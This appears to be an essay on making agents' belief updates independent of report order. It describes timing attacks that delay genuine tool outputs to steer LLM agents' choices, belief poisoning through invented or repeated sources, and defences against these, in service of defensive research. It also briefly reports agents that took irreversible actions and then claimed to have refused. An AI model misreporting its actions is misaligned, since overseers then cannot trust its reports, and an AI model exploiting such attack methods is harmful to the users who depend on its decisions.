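An agent could recognise repeats if it stored each observation with its source, but agents often don't know where a report came from. A summary may omit its sources, and a paraphrase may look like a new report. Kawada and Kellis point out that if the only evidence of a message's origin is text in the message, anyone who controls that text can claim a more trusted source.

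*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on agents with long-term memory, proposes a cautious rule for incomplete records. An agent may treat two claims as independent only if it can trace both to acceptable original sources and the claims share none of them. This stops several web pages based on one document from counting as separate confirmation. But a complete record of provenance would not always be enough, because different sources can have correlated errors, as two thermometers in the same steam do.

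An agent that doesn't know where its reports came from can still allow for copying. Suppose a robot assigns a 10% chance to all its reports being copies of a single report, and a 90% chance to their being independent. Each original report is right 80% of the time, and every report the robot has received is "closed".

| Agreeing reports | Odds of "closed" if certainly independent | Odds with a 10% chance of copying |
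|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 10 | Over 1 million to 1 | 9 to 1 |

After ten reports, the robot is less confident than it was after three. Ten independent sensors that are each wrong one time in five would rarely all agree, so their agreement suggests that the reports are copies. This calculation is also order-independent, but it depends heavily on the initial 10% chance of copying. If the robot had started with 1%, ten agreeing reports would have brought its odds to 57 to 1.

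## Does order-independence make an agent safer?

An order-independent agent can still count one observation three times. But order-independence prevents some other failures, and the case for building it into autonomous agents depends on how much those failures matter.

### The case for order-independence

Suppose an attacker controls the network that carries reports to a maintenance robot. The attacker can delay reports but can't forge, delete or copy them. If the robot adds up log-odds, the attacker can't change its final belief, because every order gives the same total. If each new report halves the weight of earlier ones, the attacker can influence its final belief by delaying a favourable report until last.

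An order-independent agent also doesn't lock in early errors, because a misleading report adds the same amount to the total wherever it falls in the sequence. The three-sigma gate, by contrast, accepted two early readings of 20 and then rejected every reading of 30. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) describes a similar hazard in language-model agents, which may settle on one interpretation early and follow it coherently to the end, whether or not it is right.

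Two copies of an order-independent agent will agree once both have all the reports, even if the reports arrived in different orders. Without this property, two robots running the same agent might disagree, and one might open a valve that the other had just closed.

Finally, an auditor can recompute an order-independent agent's conclusion from a log of its reports, even without knowing their order. An auditor can also replay an order-dependent rule if the log records the order, so this advantage matters mainly when the order is unclear, as it may be when logs come from several machines with different clocks. Order-independence also makes it easier to see what one report contributed. If the agent adds up independent log-odds, the auditor can subtract that report's log-odds from the total.

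### Acting before all the evidence is in

These benefits concern an agent's belief after it has received every report. Suppose an agent starts at 50% and will receive four independent reports, worth +1.5, +1.5, −2 and −2 in natural log-odds. They add up to −1 in any order, so the agent ends at 27%.

| Order | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5, +1.5, −2, −2 | 82% | 95.3% | 73% | 27% |
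| −2, −2, +1.5, +1.5 | 12% | 2% | 8% | 27% |

If the agent takes an irreversible action once it is 95% confident, it acts under the first order but not the second. Two supporting and two opposing reports can be arranged in six ways, and only the one in the first row reaches 95%. A random shuffle would trigger the action one time in six, while an attacker who controls the delays could trigger it every time. The agent would still end up with the correct belief, but it would already have acted on a wrong one.

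*Sequential Structure-Sensitive Residual Diagnostics for PDE Inverse Problems* (2026) draws the same distinction for statistical tests of physical models. The order of the observations doesn't affect the final total of evidence, but it does affect a rule that rejects a model as soon as the evidence crosses a threshold.

Delaying a report until after the agent acts has the same effect on the action as deleting it. If the agent knows that more reports are coming and waiting would do little harm, it should wait, even if it is already 95% confident. But it often doesn't know what is still to come.

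### Ville's inequality

A mathematical result called Ville's inequality limits how often an agent will reach a high threshold by bad luck. If a hypothesis is false, the probability that the evidence ever multiplies its odds by k or more is at most 1/k. Writing Lₜ for the factor after t reports:

P(Lₜ ≥ k for some t) ≤ 1/k

If the valve is open, a sensor that is right 80% of the time has a 20% chance of reading "closed", which multiplies the odds of "closed" by 4, and an 80% chance of reading "open", which divides them by 4. The average factor is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1/4, or exactly 1, so the odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) states the inequality for any such process, called a test martingale. A gambler who starts with £1 can reach £k at most one time in k. If the chance were higher, stopping at £k would give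 an average of more than £1, which a fair game doesn't allow.

A robot that starts at 50% needs its odds to grow by a factor of 19 to reach 95%. If the valve is open, the chance of that happening is at most 1/19, or 5.3%, even if the robot reads the sensor forever. The actual chance is 1/64, or 1.6%, because the odds change by factors of 4 and so jump from 16 to 64. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that such overshooting can make the true probability lower than the bound.

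The guarantee requires correct error rates and no double counting. It also fails if someone who has seen the evidence chooses its order. Suppose the sensor takes 20 readings of an open valve, and an attacker reads them all and delivers the "closed" ones first. The robot's confidence that the valve is closed then passes 95% whenever at least three of the 20 readings are "closed".

| Readings of an open valve | Chance of passing 95% in the original order | Chance with "closed" readings first |
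|---|---|---|
| 10 | Under 1.6% | 32% |
| 20 | Under 1.6% | 79% |
| 50 | Under 1.6% | 99.9% |

The proof assumes the next reading has only a 20% chance of being "closed", given everything that influenced the order. If the attacker sorts 20 readings to put the "closed" ones first, the first one delivered has a 99% chance of being "closed", because it is "open" only if all 20 are. Its average factor is then almost 4 instead of 1.

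If the valve is open half the time, a robot that acts on the sorted readings will be wrong in 44% of the cases where it acts, even though it is at least 98% confident each time. A robot that knew about the sorting should raise its confidence that the valve is closed only from 50% to 56% after three "closed" readings, because an open valve would also produce those first three readings 79% of the time. The order here is evidence about the sender, and a robot that only adds up the readings ignores it.

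*Interactive Martingale Tests for the Global Null* (Duan, Ramdas and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in tests that combine p-values from many experiments. If analysts use the p-values both to choose the order and to calculate the running total, the total is no longer a martingale. The paper proposes masking the p-values, so that the analyst sees both 0.02 and 0.98 as 0.02, and a hidden bit records which is which. If none of the experiments has a real effect, that bit is as random as a coin toss, so ordering by the masked values doesn't bias the total.

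For an agent, this suggests letting the scheduling software see which sensor sent a report but not what the report says. Encrypting the reports could achieve this if the size and timing of messages didn't reveal their contents.

Choosing when the agent must decide can cause similar trouble. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2024) simulated sequences of independent zeros and ones and tracked a measure of evidence against their randomness. The measure should average at most 1 at any stopping point its guarantee covers. But when they stopped at the first run of five zeros, which the measure doesn't record, the average was 1.39. An attacker with information missing from the agent's running total could likewise demand a decision at a favourable moment. Choe and Ramdas show how to restore the guarantee, but the correction weakens the evidence.

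### Experiments in which timing changed what agents did

Two 2026 experiments directly tested the timing of tool outputs. The first, *ChronosAttack* (Vashagh, 2026), delayed authentic tool responses without changing them. A model read three responses, then had to choose a cloud-backup provider or a shipping partner from three options. Delays of 136 and 66 milliseconds were enough to change the order of the responses. The prompt included instructions to consider all the evidence together and not to treat arrival position as a sign of importance.

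The table shows how often each model chose the attacker's target in 30 runs per order:

| Model | Cloud, normal order | Cloud, delayed | Shipping, normal order | Shipping, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 83% | 10% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 7% | 100% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7% | 13% | 13% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 93% | 0% | 0% |

The models could revise their choice until all three responses had arrived, so an action threshold doesn't explain why their final judgements depended on the order. Vashagh found the attacking orders by testing GPT-5.6 Sol and used them unchanged on the other models, which may be why Gemini moved away from the target. The experiment used only two invented decisions, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not how often they would work on deployed agents.

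In *The Scheduler Is a Hidden Retriever*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how timing affects what an agent searches for. They gave agents the same six documents in different orders and allowed one search. In one example, the agent had to compare when two film directors died. When one director's name appeared in the first two documents, the agent searched for his biography and found the date. In another run the name came later, so the agent used its only search to identify him and never got the date.

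When agents had to decide after seeing two of the six documents, the documents they retrieved differed by 12 to 24 percentage points more between runs with different orders than between runs with the same order. Presenting the two documents in a fixed order hardly helped, because changing the original order still changed which two the agents had. The effect almost disappeared when agents waited for all six documents before deciding.

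If the agents searched early, differences remained even after all six documents had arrived, and no order-independent rule for combining evidence can undo them.

The order of items within one tool output can matter too. In *The Default Trap* (2026), reversing a list of accounts made agents 63 to 98 percentage points less likely to select the default account.

### Objections and replies

Order-independence does not protect against an attacker who controls the content or number of reports. Majority voting ignores order, but Feng and colleagues found that its accuracy fell rapidly as misleading advice became dominant. An attacker who can create reports can also exploit double counting, and so has little need to change the order of reports.

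Order-independence removes one method of attack, which is to manipulate the order in which reports reach the agent. This method is hard to detect because a delayed report is authentic and passes every check on its content, whereas a digital signature can expose a forged or altered report. The agent still needs other defences against other attacks.

Another objection to order-independence is that old evidence should count for less when the world changes. This is even clearer for instructions. If an operator permits a deletion at 09:00 and forbids it at 09:05, the agent should follow the later message, not average the two. But an agent that compares time stamps can do this whatever order the messages arrive in, provided the time stamps are trustworthy. This doesn't help if the agent deletes the files before the second message arrives.

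The third objection is that people may mistake stable answers for accurate ones. Ren and colleagues compared two ways for DeepSeek V4 Flash to read a complete set of documents before deciding what to do. On one set of questions, accuracy was 66% when the model read the documents all at once and 90% when it took notes on them one by one. Both methods were about equally insensitive to delivery order, so a test of stability alone wouldn't have shown which was more accurate.

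In Vashagh's results for the shipping task, Gemini always chose the target when all the responses arrived together in a fixed order, but never when it answered separately for each of the six orders and took a vote. Both procedures prevent arrival order from affecting the answer, yet they led Gemini to different choices.

A stable mistake is easier to reproduce and correct than one that appears only under certain delays, but someone still has to check the answers against the facts. Checking that two copies of an agent agree is not enough, because both may make the same mistake.

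### Comparing the remedies

The most direct protection against acting too soon is to wait for a defined batch of reports. When Vashagh's agents did this and read the responses in a fixed order, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude never chose the target. But the agent then has to wait for the slowest tool, and a missing report can block the action indefinitely. If the agent sets a time limit, an attacker only has to delay the unwelcome report until the limit passes. If the agent instead refuses to act without that report, the attacker can prevent actions but not cause them.

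Agents don't always need to wait for all their documents before starting work. Ren and colleagues built a system that divides a question into parts and starts each part once the documents for that part have arrived. It also fixes in advance which part may use a limited search, because giving the search to whichever part finished first made the results depend on timing again. The system was almost as stable across different arrival orders as across repeated runs of the same order. It gave its final answers 3% sooner than when it waited for all the initial documents, without losing accuracy.

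Requiring an agent to make the same early choice whichever documents it has read so far is a poor alternative. Suppose ten sets of documents each call for a different search, but any of them could begin with the same uninformative pages. If the first pages to arrive must not affect the choice, the agent has to choose the same way for all ten sets. If each search finds only one target, the agent will fail in at least nine of the ten cases on average, even when it has already read a page that identifies the right search.

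Ren and colleagues also point to CALM, a result from database theory that links agreement without coordination to monotonicity. A rule is monotone if more data never overturns its conclusions. "Stop the pump if any sensor reports a fire" is monotone, so the robot can act on the first alarm. "Start the pump if the valve is probably closed" isn't, because a later report could show that the valve is open, and waiting matters most for conclusions that can be overturned in this way.

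Waiting only before irreversible actions reduces the delay, but someone has to decide which actions are irreversible. *POLAR* (2026) uses a hand-written list of how each tool's effects can be undone. People can inspect the list, but it may contain mistakes. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) lets a model issue tool calls early and change or cancel them before they run, but notes that irreversible calls can't always start early.

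Software outside the model should enforce the wait. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of making mistakes. A gate blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. This reduced harmful corrections by about 72%, although many agents still accepted the accusation. Software can also control when an agent stops searching. According to *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents often recognised that a result was useless but kept searching, and five models succeeded more often when software used their judgements to stop the search.

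Checking whether a model gives the same answer when the reports are reordered protects against acting on an answer that depends on their order. Vashagh had each model answer for all six orders of the reports and abstain unless at least four answers agreed. In the cloud task, Claude's answers split three to three in all ten trials, so it always abstained. Using one fixed order had hidden this disagreement. But the method can't be used until all the reports are available, and with many reports it can test only a sample of orders. It also blocks some actions that would have been right.

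Limiting each source's influence protects against a single false or compromised source. If no source can multiply the odds by more than 4, one source can't raise a belief from 50% to above 80%, however many reports it sends. But an honest source whose evidence deserves a factor of 100 is also limited to 4. The result stays order-independent only if the agent adds up everything from a source before applying the limit. Limiting the running total, as OctoMap does, makes the order matter.

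An attacker can get around this limit by inventing sources. Three fake sources that all report "closed" would raise the robot's confidence in that answer from 50% to 98%. Provenance records help by showing which reports share an origin. Agents can also use these records when choosing actions. *PROVISO* (2026), for example, checks a proposed action against trusted observations before the program carries it out. But even a complete record doesn't show that a source is right, and an agent with incomplete records has to delay or discount some genuine reports.

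| Remedy | Protects against | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a batch | Acting on a misleading early part of the evidence | False, copied or withheld reports | Delay |
| Checking reorderings | Answers that depend on order | False or copied reports | Many model runs, and some abstentions |
| Limiting each source | One false or compromised source | Invented or colluding sources | Strong honest evidence counts for less |
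| Provenance records | Hidden copies and false claims of origin | Trusted sources that are wrong | Record-keeping, and reports of unknown origin |

### Auditable belief updates

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies. In the system it describes, a language model can propose a change to a stored belief but can't make it. Separate software traces the evidence to its original sources, checks its quality, and then accepts, reduces, postpones or rejects the change. The software records each decision for later inspection.

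The software also caps the size of each change. For a belief with uncertainty u, the largest change it allows is:

B = η × Q × (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Here η sets the overall scale, Q measures the quality and independence of the evidence, and r measures signs of manipulation, such as false urgency or repetition without support. All except η lie between 0 and 1. Another check compares a belief's total change over time with the total evidence for it.

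Li and colleagues tested the system on GPT-4o-mini, an older and relatively weak model. Over four rounds, attackers tried to plant false beliefs by repeating claims from one source or gradually changing what a trusted source said.

| Defence | Unsafe changes accepted, out of 240 | Legitimate changes blocked, out of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified sources | 24 | 0 |
| Classifier trained on provenance | 20 | 10 |
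| System without the source-dependence and history checks | 74 | 0 |
| Full system | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row suggests that tracing shared sources and tracking accumulated changes provided most of the protection. Without those two checks, the system accepted as many unsafe changes as an agent with no defence, so this experiment gives no evidence that the cap helps by itself. The experiment also doesn't show which check mattered more, because the researchers removed both together.

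The result of zero is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.6%. Li and colleagues call for more tests with forged provenance and corrupted source registries. In a separate test on deceptive requests involving images, the system reduced unsafe responses from 68% to 8% and blocked 2.5% of harmless ones. Stricter settings reduced unsafe responses to 1.8% but blocked 19% of harmless ones.

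The cap doesn't generally preserve order-independence, because it depends on the agent's current uncertainty. Suppose beliefs are in log-odds, η = 2, Q = 1 and r = 0, and the first report lowers the uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.25. The cap is then 1 for the first report and 1.5 for the second. If one report proposes a change of +2 and the other −1:

| Order | First change | Second change | Final probability |
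|---|---|---|---|
| +2, then −1 | +1 | −1 | 50% |
| −1, then +2 | −1 | +1.5 | 62% |

Without the cap, the agent would reach 73% in either order. The formula also limits the agent to smaller changes when it is less certain, whereas a Kalman filter moves most when its estimate is uncertain. So if uncertainty falls as reports arrive, an attacker who can delay a strong report gains influence by sending it last.

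Replacing u with a fixed number would remove this order effect but might leave others. The language model is given the current belief when it proposes a change, so the proposal may already depend on the order. The software also discards rejected changes, so it may lose a surprising claim that arrives before its supporting evidence, just as the robot lost the poor sensor's report by deleting it.
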